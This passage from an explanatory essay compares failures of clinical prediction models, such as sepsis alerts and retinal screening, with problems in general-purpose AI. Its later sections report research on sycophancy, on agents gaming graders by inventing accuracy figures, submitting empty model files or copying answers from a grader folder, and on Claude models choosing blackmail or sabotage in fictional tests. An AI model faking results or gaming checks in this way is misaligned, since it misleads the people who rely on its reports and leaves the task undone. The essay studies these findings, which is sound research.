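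*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves that a tension of this kind is fundamental. The more a model's predictions change the world, the harder it is to learn from the resulting data. The paper also finds, however, that retraining on altered data can improve the guarantees on a model's accuracy for new people. Its example is assignment to job training, not medical care.

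Hiding the model's scores for a held-out group of patients would not have solved the asthma problem. It would have removed only the model's influence on treatment. The group's asthma patients would still have gone to intensive care as part of ordinary care, so a model trained on their records would still have associated asthma with low risk.

Vaid's team recommends that health systems record which patients' care a prediction has affected, so that developers can at least identify the altered records. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes intervention tests to detect whether predictions change outcomes. It also examines models that account for the issued prediction when predicting the outcome. The same model could steer patients toward different outcomes depending on the decision rule attached to it, which the paper treats as both an ethical and a technical concern.

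Official guidance has mostly focused on accuracy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that the FDA's principles for monitoring AI devices, and a paper from its European counterpart, center on predictive performance after deployment. Balcarcel and colleagues note that the TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline does not require developers to report how treatment prompted by a model might affect the model's later performance. Under such monitoring, the radiotherapy model's rise in AUROC from 0.75 to 0.85 would count as an improvement.

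## Field studies and trials of models in use

A model's accuracy can rise while patients do worse, and it can fall when clinicians act on its warnings and prevent the outcomes it predicted. To learn whether a model helps, researchers have to study patients whose doctors and nurses are using it, and few have done so. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reviewed 11 studies of machine learning alerts for sepsis in emergency care. Only three measured effects on treatment or patients. The other eight built or validated models.

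### Google's eye-screening system in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness unless the damage is caught early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and about 200 retinal specialists, so nurses photograph patients' eyes at check-ups and send the images to a specialist elsewhere. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied 11 Thai clinics that used a Google model to grade the images on the spot. They observed and interviewed the nurses.

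Beede and colleagues report that nurses could often see that an eye was abnormal but not how serious the problem was. Before the model arrived, nurses usually emailed normal-looking images to a specialist in batches covering several weeks, and answers typically took another one to two weeks. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), the model could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes, with an accuracy above 90%.

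Google's eye-screening model rejected more than a fifth of the images taken in the clinics. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and, to keep its grades accurate, designed it to reject any image below a set quality. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. They had to tell patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses found this frustrating, especially when they thought the eye was healthy, and they sometimes wasted time retaking or editing images. Uploading every image over slow internet connections caused more delays. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

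The image-quality threshold is part of the model's specification, but accuracy on graded images doesn't include the effects of rejecting the others. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have eye disease that needs a specialist. The model rejects 210 images, at the same rate for patients with and without disease, and those patients are referred to a specialist. It grades the other 790 with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Its accuracy on the graded images is about 94%, but it refers 36 patients unnecessarily because of wrong grades and another 189 because of rejected images. Rejecting a blurred image is still safer than guessing, and the referrals would have been much less of a burden on patients if a specialist had worked in the same building.

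*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a study of 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening program, reports that the model was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. Specialists checked every image as a precaution. The program referred 31.5% of the patients, but that figure includes both those with eye disease or poor vision and those whose images the model could not grade.

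Some nurses benefited from the system. They had hoped to learn from its grades and to use them as evidence when doctors dismissed their readings. Beede told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool. The Google team began working on changes with local staff, such as letting nurses use their own judgment in borderline cases. Google says the model has since supported more than 600,000 screenings, and it now licenses the model to partners in India and Thailand.

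The field study explains how an accurate model made work harder, which tests on stored images could not have shown. But it had no comparison group and did not track patients' sight, so it can't show whether the model helped them. Even a patient sent on a needless trip may have been better off than one who used to wait weeks for an answer. The number of screenings can't show this either.

### The randomized trial of Epic's first sepsis alert

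In *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of an alert from the first Epic sepsis model. From August to December 2019, they randomly assigned patients in MetroHealth's main emergency department in Cleveland to standard care with or without the alert. The alert flagged the patient's electronic record and notified the department's pharmacist. For patients assigned to standard care alone, the software silenced the alerts but recorded when they would have appeared, according to Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*.

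| | With alerts | Standard care | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 285 | 313 | |
| Median time from arrival to antibiotics | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours | 0.039 |
| Median days alive and out of hospital, of 28 | 24.1 | 22.5 | 0.011 |

Patients in the alert group received antibiotics about 42 minutes sooner. The two groups had similar rates of antibiotic use and fluid resuscitation, so there was no sign that the alert sped up treatment by leading doctors to treat more patients unnecessarily.

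The second outcome combines survival with time out of hospital, so it doesn't show how many deaths the alert prevented, if any. A gain of 1.6 days is surprisingly large for antibiotics given 42 minutes sooner, and chance may have contributed to it. The trial took place in one department over five months. It tested the flag and the pharmacist's notification together, so a simpler rule that notified the pharmacist might have worked as well.

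### How a weak model can speed up treatment

The trial's result can be consistent with the Michigan validation, in which the same model had an AUROC of only 0.63. The model may have ranked patients better at MetroHealth, but even a model that ranks patients poorly can reduce the average wait for antibiotics if staff act on its alerts. Without that response, even a perfect model would save no time. Suppose 70 of 1,000 emergency patients have sepsis and would each wait three hours for antibiotics. With Michigan's sensitivity of 33% and specificity of 83%, the model flags 23 of the 70, along with 158 patients who don't have sepsis. If a pharmacist's prompting halves the wait for those 23, the average wait for all 70 falls by about half an hour.

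The 158 false alarms are a modest burden if the pharmacist only has to glance at a chart, but a serious one if a doctor has to examine each patient, as the Michigan team assumed when it counted eight evaluations for every case of sepsis.

An alert triggered by a doctor's own orders can still serve as a reminder. Hours can pass between a doctor's first suspicion and the first dose of antibiotics, and a pharmacist who sees the alert can ask about the delay. Nobody has shown that the alert worked this way at MetroHealth, though Tarabichi told Contagion that the pharmacists appreciated the system most and felt more connected to treatment decisions.

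Tarabichi drew a similar distinction between the two studies. A validation study measures how well the model performs, whereas the trial tested whether a physician can do better with it. An alert can therefore perform poorly in validation and still help physicians, but helping at one hospital does not mean it will help elsewhere. MDedge's *Sepsis predictor tool falls short in emergency setting* (2022) described results from more than 200 patients in another emergency department, where Epic's model made little difference to how soon septic patients received antibiotics.

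### TREWS and the problem of late answers

TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, is a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins University. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied it at five hospitals, where it monitored 590,736 patients. According to the systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), their main comparison covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before anyone started antibiotics. Excluding patients already on antibiotics avoided crediting the alert with treatment that had begun without it.

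The team compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert was not confirmed by then. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) reports that, after adjustment for other differences, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). This is a relative reduction of 18.7%, which implies death rates of about 14% in the first group and 18% in the second.

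Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so the result concerns how promptly alerts were answered and doesn't show how patients would have done without them. The hospitals also did not choose at random whose alert to answer first. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that patients whose alerts were answered late may have had smaller or overwhelmed care teams, which could have affected their survival with or without an alert.

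As a hypothetical example, suppose half of 1,000 septic patients arrive at quiet times, when 12% die, and half at busy times, when 20% die. Suppose also that clinicians answer more alerts promptly at quiet times, but that answering promptly does not improve any patient's outcome.

| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, prompt answer | 400 | 48 | 12% |
| Quiet, late answer | 100 | 12 | 12% |
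| Busy, prompt answer | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Busy, late answer | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| All prompt answers | 600 | 88 | 14.7% |
| All late answers | 400 | 72 | 18.0% |

The gap in the example is 3.3 points, as large as the one reported for TREWS, although the alert has no effect. Roy Adams told Freethink that the team had tried to control for as many factors as possible. If the records showed which hours were busy, making the comparison separately for quiet and busy periods would remove the gap. But statistical adjustment cannot correct for something that nobody recorded, such as a nurse being occupied with another emergency.

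The comparison could also understate the benefit of confirming alerts promptly, because clinicians may confirm them fastest for the patients who look sickest, and those patients are more likely to die.

Physicians or advanced practice providers evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts over two years. Staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. The article gives much of the credit to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design TREWS, but also notes that the two systems differed in their training data, prediction targets and institutional support. The two percentages may also measure different things, since acknowledging an alert can take one click.

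*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, which describes interviews with 20 clinicians at a 285-bed community hospital, reports that the hospital had used a rule-based pop-up sepsis alert before TREWS. A before-and-after study there would therefore have compared TREWS with another alert, not with unaided care.

### COMPOSER in San Diego

COMPOSER is a neural network that predicts sepsis within the next four hours from vital signs, laboratory results, existing illnesses, medications, age and sex. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues evaluated it in two emergency departments of the University of California San Diego (*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, 2024). They compared 5,065 septic patients from the 705 days before the alert went live, in December 2022, with 1,152 from the 145 days after.

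The team fitted a statistical model to data from the months before the alert was introduced and used it to forecast what would have happened without the alert. The forecast allowed for season, trends, patient numbers, COVID-19 infections and how ill patients were.

| | Before | Forecast without alert | With alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Received the full set of recommended sepsis care | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
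| Received antibiotics on time | 82.8% | 82.8% | 84.6% |
| Received full fluids within three hours, if in shock or with low blood pressure | 54.2% | 53.9% | 59.3% |

The actual death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower than forecast (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5). Boussina and colleagues estimate that this meant 22 additional survivors in five months. The fall was statistically significant at the "safety net" hospital but not at the specialist referral hospital.

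More than half of the estimated reduction, 1.1 points, comes from the forecast that the death rate would otherwise have risen. The actual rate fell by only 0.8 points, which chance could easily explain. There was good reason to expect a rise, since sepsis outcomes tend to be worse in winter and the alert ran only from December to April. But the earlier data covered just two winters, one of them only partly, and both were during the pandemic.

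As in the study of two children's emergency departments, the death rate may also have fallen because the alert led doctors to recognize milder cases. The number of septic patients rose from about 7.2 to 7.9 a day, while the number who died stayed at about 0.75 a day. But patients' organ function and lactate levels at the start of sepsis were similar in both periods, which is evidence against this explanation, and the rise in cases might have been due to winter alone.

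The estimate of 22 lives saved is hard to reconcile with the number of alerts. COMPOSER produced about 235 alerts a month, or roughly 1,120 in the whole period. At the 20% PPV found in earlier tests, about 225 of those alerts were for patients with sepsis. At the forecast death rate, about 26 of these patients would have died without the alert, and saving 22 of them would be an extraordinary success. The estimate is less implausible if the alerts were more accurate in use or went to patients at unusually high risk. Some of the benefit could also have come from the training and feedback that nurses received with the alert, which Boussina and colleagues suggest may have made staff more aware of sepsis in general.

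The evidence that nurses responded to the alerts is stronger. They answered more than half of them with "Will Notify MD Immediately" and left only 5.9% unacknowledged, with no sign of a decline over five months. Each nurse saw an average of 1.65 alerts a month. The hospital had limited the number by blocking alerts for patients already being treated for sepsis and muting further alerts for eight to twelve hours after a nurse answered one. Physicians had also reviewed the model's output during a silent trial, and the developers had adjusted the model in response.

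Patients got antibiotics sooner when nurses said they would notify a doctor. For an 80-year-old man with typical test results, the study's formula gives 7.7 hours from triage to antibiotics after that response, compared with 14.5 hours after "No infection suspected". Like the TREWS comparison, this one mixes the effect of the nurse's response with the reasons for it. A nurse may suspect no infection because the patient's symptoms are vague, and a doctor would probably take longer to treat that patient anyway.

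Like Google's eye model, COMPOSER makes no prediction for unfamiliar cases. It compares each patient's data with its training data and marks the patient "indeterminate" if they are too different. In tests on another hospital's emergency patients, it produced 78% fewer false alarms than a basic neural network, according to *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (2021). Thai patients had to travel when the eye model rejected their images, whereas an indeterminate patient in San Diego presumably got no alert and received ordinary care. That is a smaller burden, but any harm is harder to see because nobody is told when an unusual patient with sepsis goes unflagged.

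The study did not measure effects on patients who turned out not to have sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics. With a positive predictive value of 20%, four in five flagged patients would not have sepsis.

### Faster treatment and fewer deaths

A hospital that already treats sepsis quickly has less to gain from an alert, however accurate the model. A cluster-randomized trial at a large Thai hospital, described in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, tested a model with an AUROC of 0.93. The share of septic patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%, and within three hours from 89.0% to 94.5%. But the median time from triage to antibiotics fell only from 50 minutes to 46. At MetroHealth, where the median wait under standard care was three hours, the much weaker Epic model was associated with antibiotics being given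 42 minutes sooner.

*The Ramathibodi early warning score as a sepsis screening tool* (Suttapanit, Dangprasert and colleagues, 2022) compared septic patients before and after another Thai emergency department adopted the score. Among 476 patients, the score did not lead to faster antibiotic treatment.

Showing that an alert reduces deaths takes many more patients than showing that it speeds up treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* included four studies of sepsis alerts. All four found better or faster treatment, but only the two that were not randomized reported an effect on mortality. The two randomized trials were far too small to show whether their alerts saved lives. A trial needs about 4,100 septic patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 11.4% to 9.5%. The MetroHealth trial had 285 and 313 patients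 in its two groups, and the Thai trial had 256 and 318. At San Diego's rate of about eight septic patients a day, enrolling the required 8,200 or so would take nearly three years.

Small trials can exaggerate a model's benefit. Boussina and colleagues cite a randomized trial of a sepsis algorithm in 142 patients that found lower mortality in the group with alerts. If 20% of the control group in such a trial died, mortality in the alert group would have to be about 8% for the difference to be statistically significant. If the true effect is modest, any significant result from a trial of this size will therefore overstate it.

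Studies of hospital records can include many more patients, but they lack random assignment. *Digital innovation in healthcare* (2025) examined several sepsis screening tools, each with its own algorithm, using the records of 718,000 patients in English hospitals from 2010 to 2020. The odds of death within 30 days were 5% to 12% lower after the hospital groups introduced the tools, but some of that improvement had begun earlier. After the researchers adjusted for existing trends, the reduction was significant in two of the three groups that had introduced a tool.

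Those two results are encouraging, but another change in sepsis care at about the same time could have produced them. The hospital groups could have guarded against this by switching on the alerts in a few hospitals at a time, in random order. Every hospital would still have received the alerts, and mortality rates at those waiting would have shown how much mortality was falling without them.

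## What carries over to general-purpose AI systems

A sepsis alert has one purpose, so a hospital can switch it on in some places and not others and compare the deaths. A language model, by contrast, answers questions on almost any subject, and an agent is a language model that can also act, for example by running programs. Developers of these general-purpose systems still have to turn a purpose into a label, choose a measure of success, release the system into settings unlike those it was trained on, and let people or software act on its output. Medical models have failed at each of these four steps, and researchers have now studied all four in language models.

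### Human approval as a label

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining it learns to predict text, and in supervised fine-tuning it learns to imitate example answers. Many developers then add preference training, in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will choose, and the language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This last stage is meant to produce good answers, but the label it uses is human approval.

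People sometimes approve of an answer because it agrees with them. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied how this leads to sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion or an objection from the user. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

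Training can magnify this preference. In the idealized version the team analyzes, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of optimization, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time before training, and every agreeing answer gets one point more reward than every correcting answer, agreement rises to 54% at β = 1 and 76% at β = 2. If the correcting answers get the extra point instead, agreement falls to 14% and 5%, respectively.

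An experiment showed the same split when researchers had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model gave agreement higher scores and fell on the others.

Approval is an imperfect measure of answer quality, much as cost is an imperfect measure of medical need. Each matches what it is meant to measure in many cases and departs from it in a predictable group of others. But optimizing harder for approval makes answers worse wherever the reward favors agreement with the user, whereas predicting cost more accurately would have left the health gap between Black and White patients about the same.

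However, preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three families of open models, using versions saved after each stage of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

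Part of the disagreement arises because "sycophancy" covers different behaviors. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five lineages on multiple-choice questions. Every model with only pretraining already leaned toward a claim placed in the prompt, and more so if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Abandoning a correct answer because the user objects was largely absent at that stage but appeared in every version with later training.

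The two studies still conflict on one point. In Yang's tests, pretrained models abandoned correct answers under pressure 59% to 78% of the time, more often than the models fine-tuned from them. But Yang's pressure included reasons and citations, while Yao used a plain objection without either. A pretrained model might keep its answer when simply contradicted but change it when given a bad argument.

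If these results hold for larger commercial models, a better approval label would not remove all sycophancy. Changing the cost algorithm's label removed most of its measured bias with the same inputs and training process. But a language model can learn sycophancy from several sets of training data, and developers would have to correct each one.

### High scores without the intended work

In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model more sycophantic. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI accepts in *Expanding on sycophancy* that such feedback can favor agreeable answers. Before the launch, its evaluations had generally looked good, and the few users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Asking users whether they like a model cannot reveal that they like it for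 the wrong reason, just as comparing predicted with actual costs could not reveal that some patients were sicker than others with the same score.

Agents can go further and engage in reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a weakness in how success is measured, without doing the intended task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models, most from 2025 or earlier, multi-step jobs such as processing data and searching log files. A grader that the models could not access recalculated the correct results, and a separate check searched the activity logs for shortcuts.

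One AI agent was assigned to train and evaluate a prediction model. It read the automatic checker, saw that it tested only for accuracy figures and a model file, and submitted invented figures with an empty file. Another agent found precomputed answers in a folder meant for the grader and copied them. The copying resembles the leakage in the first Epic sepsis model, except that Epic's developers had supplied the antibiotic orders as inputs, while the agent found the answers itself by searching the files.

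A model's success rate did not show whether it used exploits. OpenAI's o3 completed 87.9% of the tasks correctly and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5%, but o3 used exploits in 11.8% of runs and Opus in none. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate, 13.9%. It learned mainly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. DeepSeek-V3 came from the same pretrained model but relied more on example answers, and its exploit rate was 0.6%. The comparison suggests that reinforcement learning encourages reward hacking, although the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

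Making the evaluation harder to exploit, for example by restricting file access and checking each step, cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. The share of tasks completed barely changed (83.2% and 82.8%), so most of the models' success had not depended on exploits. On harder versions of the tasks, the average exploit rate across the 13 models rose from 4.6% to 9.2%, and even Opus used exploits in 1.2% of runs.

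*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly all of a newer group of coding models also tried to obtain answers instead of working them out. They did this mostly on the hardest problems, and some recognized the test setting.

Reward hacking can also spread beyond the task on which a model learned it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had learned to cheat in one programming exercise also cheated on a separate set of coding problems, where up to 14% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats. These percentages depend heavily on the tasks and tools, so they don't describe agents in general, just as a sepsis model's PPV at one hospital doesn't describe its PPV everywhere. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also warns against pooling different kinds of reward hacking into one rate.

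### Training on cases like the test

A system can behave well in the setting its developers trained it for and badly in another. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional tests that gave them a goal, tools and an unethical way to succeed. The team concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. Testing the models with tools was therefore a distribution shift, as the term is used for clinical models.

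They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on different sets of examples. The sizes are in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process.

| Additional training data | Size | Misaligned actions in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Cases like the test, with good behavior | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of cases, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of these cases, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
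| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The models in the last two rows did equally well on the test, but the one trained on advice did better in a separate set of automated audits, where training on cases like the test did not reduce misalignment. The advice data looked much less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. The quality of the advice mattered a lot, since misaligned actions rose to 19% when the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to follow Anthropic's written principles.

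A hospital would make a similar mistake if it judged a sepsis model only by the billing codes its developer trained it on. In the Claude experiment, though, the test was informative at first. Training on similar cases made it less so, because a low score no longer indicated good behavior elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky for this reason.

The audits cover only a finite set of situations, and the company that trained the models also designed the tests. Most of the experiments used small and medium-sized Claude models. The team says its methods would not stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training rewarded that behavior.

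### A language model in emergency triage

Hospitals can also use a general-purpose model for a clinical task, and both kinds of problem can then occur together. In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Zhang (2026) asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rate the urgency of 220 emergency visits on a five-level scale. The study added one sentence about the patient at a time, covering 32 characteristics such as insurance, housing and mode of arrival, each with two opposite wordings.

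The two wordings produced significantly different average ratings for three quarters of the characteristics. Chance alone would produce one or two such results among 32 tests. For some characteristics, both wordings moved the rating in the same direction, as if the topic mattered more than what the sentence said about it.

Not all of these shifts are errors. One sentence mentioned frequent fatigue, and the ambulance sentence mentioned a delay in getting transport, both of which could matter to a triage nurse. A better test would change the social detail without mentioning any possible symptom.

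Zhang also found that White patients were more likely than Black patients to arrive by ambulance at the same recorded urgency. Since the model treated ambulance arrival as a sign of severity, it could favor White patients even if it ignored race. The average effect is the shift in the rating multiplied by the difference in ambulance use. If an ambulance moves the rating by 0.4 levels, and 50% of White patients but 35% of Black patients arrive in one, the average gap is 0.06 levels. That is small, but the effect could still change the order of two patients near a cut-off. Zhang inferred this racial effect and did not measure it in the model's ratings. The study also tested only one small, older model, which cannot represent current models.

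### People's responses to the output

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model were less willing to repair it than those who used a less flattering one. The sycophantic answers were also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict (p < 0.001). Yet participants rated these answers higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

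If a developer used those ratings as a reward, the next version would learn from approval that the flattery had produced. Retraining a clinical model on data from patients whose care it has affected creates a similar loop. The hospital in the radiotherapy example at least recorded the extra deaths, but a developer who collects only ratings has no record of the friendships that users failed to repair.

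### Goodhart's law

These failures are often grouped under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms.

Regressional Goodhart comes from random error. If a measure M equals the goal G plus noise, choosing the highest values of M also selects for high noise. When G and the noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, candidates who score two points above average on M are, on average, only one point above average on G. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest person is probably not the best player.

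In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes a measure into a range where it no longer tracks the goal. For example, a wind gauge that works well in ordinary weather may read too low in a storm, so damage estimates based on its readings would be wrong for the worst winds. The UK liver score similarly gave implausible results for patients with both a tumor and a failing liver, who were rare in its data. However, unusual patients, rather than optimization, took the model outside its range.

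Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a measure without changing the outcome it is meant to track, as when a teacher raises students' grades without teaching them anything. Similarly, holding rehabilitation stays close to nH Predict's forecasts would make the forecasts come true without helping patients recover faster.

In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different goals manipulates the measure. In a well-known story about colonial India, British officials paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) states that this mechanism was not expected in its experiments because the models were not powerful enough to manipulate the measure. The agents that forged results in Thaman's tests did manipulate their measure, though they may not have had anything resembling goals of their own.

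The cost label doesn't fit this scheme neatly. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a breakdown that optimization causes, but Black patients had lower costs at the same level of illness before any algorithm ranked them. The closest match is what the paper calls an ignored additional cause, in this case access to care.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimizing a measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is extremely large. When the gap is random noise with few extreme values, further optimization mostly wastes effort. When there are rare but enormous errors, a system that searches widely enough to find them can end up choosing options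 mainly because of those errors.

### An objective that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study objectives that are correct but incomplete. In their model, the system's objective includes only some of the attributes of the world that people value. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually requires lowering another.

Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue A, quality of engagement B, variety of content C and the community's well-being D, all equally. The true value is therefore

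U = A + B + C + D,

and limited attention and screen space impose the constraint

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100.

Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and variety are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective, so the system maximizes their sum. Suppose the system starts with high variety and well-being, no attribute can fall below zero, and no resources are wasted.

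| | A | B | C | D | Objective, A + B | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| After some optimization | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| After more | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Maximum | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective improves in every row. The true value rises at first, which would encourage the designers to continue, and then falls below where it started. This happens because each attribute takes more resources to increase as it grows. At level s, increasing an attribute uses resources at a rate of 2s, so each extra unit of resources adds 1/(2s) of value. At the start, that is 1/2 for revenue and 1/14 for well-being, so moving resources from well-being to revenue raises the true value. When every attribute is at 5, all four rates are 1/10. Beyond that point, the system loses more value than it gains.

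The loss is limited here because no attribute can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns worlds where an attribute omitted from the objective can fall much further. It assumes that, for any level of value u, the possible states worth at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that any change to the world, taken far enough, becomes impossible or undesirable. If an omitted attribute can also fall low enough, fully optimizing any fixed, incomplete objective eventually brings the true value below u, however low u is.

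A clinical risk score rarely meets the theorem's condition of full optimization. The cost algorithm, for example, did not continue to search for ways to lower spending. The theorem is more relevant to a system that can keep changing its surroundings.

Two remedies follow from the model. The first is for the system to leave the omitted attributes unchanged. If it can, every gain in a suitably chosen objective is a real gain, but designers would have to protect things they had never listed. The second is for designers to revise the objective as conditions change. In the example, they would stop rewarding revenue once all four attributes reached 5. Revision works only if the system wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how often people intervene, and does not obstruct them. NHS Blood and Transplant took more than four years to update the data behind its liver score, which would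 be far too slow for an agent that acts every few seconds.

An objective can also be wrong even if it omits nothing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that slightly rewarding a useful intermediate step as if it were the goal can cause severe misalignment. In its example, the intermediate step earns a twentieth of the reward for the goal, but an agent that reaches the goal must spend a long time afterward without reward. Staying at the intermediate step gives a higher average reward, so the agent never goes on to the goal.

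### How agents differ from risk scores

Training a clinical model is also a form of optimization, but the deployed model only calculates a number from its inputs. A sepsis model, for example, cannot order a blood test to make its prediction come true. Any pressure to improve a measure came from people or organizations, such as a manager enforcing a target for length of stay. By contrast, an AI agent can try several approaches, inspect the files around it and choose an action that no developer foresaw.

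A clinical model's label is also written down, so someone who learns that a model predicts next year's cost can compare cost with illness and find the problem. A general-purpose model learns from pretraining text, example answers, preferences and sometimes automatic rewards, so nobody can look up a single recorded quantity to see what it has learned to do. The sycophancy studies had to test saved versions from each stage of training to find out where one behavior began. Outsiders can't do this if a company releases only the finished model.

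Researchers can check many medical predictions against a reference test. Among the tasks given to general-purpose AI systems, coding tasks come closest to this, because a grader can recalculate the answer. There is no comparable test of whether advice about a quarrel was good or whether an agent would behave well in a situation nobody has tried. The difference between medicine and general-purpose AI is one of degree, though, because sepsis has no agreed reference test either.

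A clinical model also cannot detect that it is being tested. Researchers at Michigan could compare the stored scores with new definitions of sepsis, knowing that the comparison would not change the scores. If an agent recognizes a test and behaves differently because of it, a good result may show only how the agent behaves when tested. But evidence that an agent recognized a test does not prove that its behavior changed.

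### Whether these are the same problem

One view is that the medical failures are small-scale cases of AI misalignment. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) supports this view by treating failures of metrics in ordinary institutions as examples of Goodhart's law. On this view, cost, user approval and passing a software test are all proxies, and a more capable system will only be faster at finding where the proxy differs from the purpose.

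The evidence on testing fits this view well. Predicted costs looked accurate in both racial groups, OpenAI's trials looked good, and training on cases like the test nearly eliminated misaligned actions in that test. In each case, the fault was hidden by something the measure shared with the training, and evidence from elsewhere was more informative.

The medical cases resemble reward hacking less closely in the role optimization played. If they were small versions of reward hacking, optimizing harder for the label should have made the faults worse. That did not happen with the cost label, and the QRISK2 errors came from mistranslated codes, so a system that did no searching would have had the same faults.

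The opposing view is that these were failures of measurement and governance, which offer little evidence about AI agents. This view fits the medical cases better. Hospitals adopted the first Epic sepsis model before anyone had tested it independently, and regulators kept a weak accuracy standard for oximeters. Better measurement and more outside testing could have exposed these problems without a theory of misaligned AI.

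The clinical cases are still relevant to agents. Better measurement, mainly restricted access and stricter checks, also reduced reward hacking by almost 90% in Thaman's experiment. Kutasov and colleagues traced blackmail in their tests largely to a gap between training and use, a problem hospitals have also had with prediction models. Managers who understand why a sepsis model needs testing on local patients have good reason to distrust results an agent achieved in an easier setting.

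The second view is right about strategic behavior. None of the clinical models described here hid its errors, resisted correction or behaved better because it recognized an audit. Their record therefore can't be used to estimate how often a capable agent would do these things, and researchers have to measure that by studying such agents directly.
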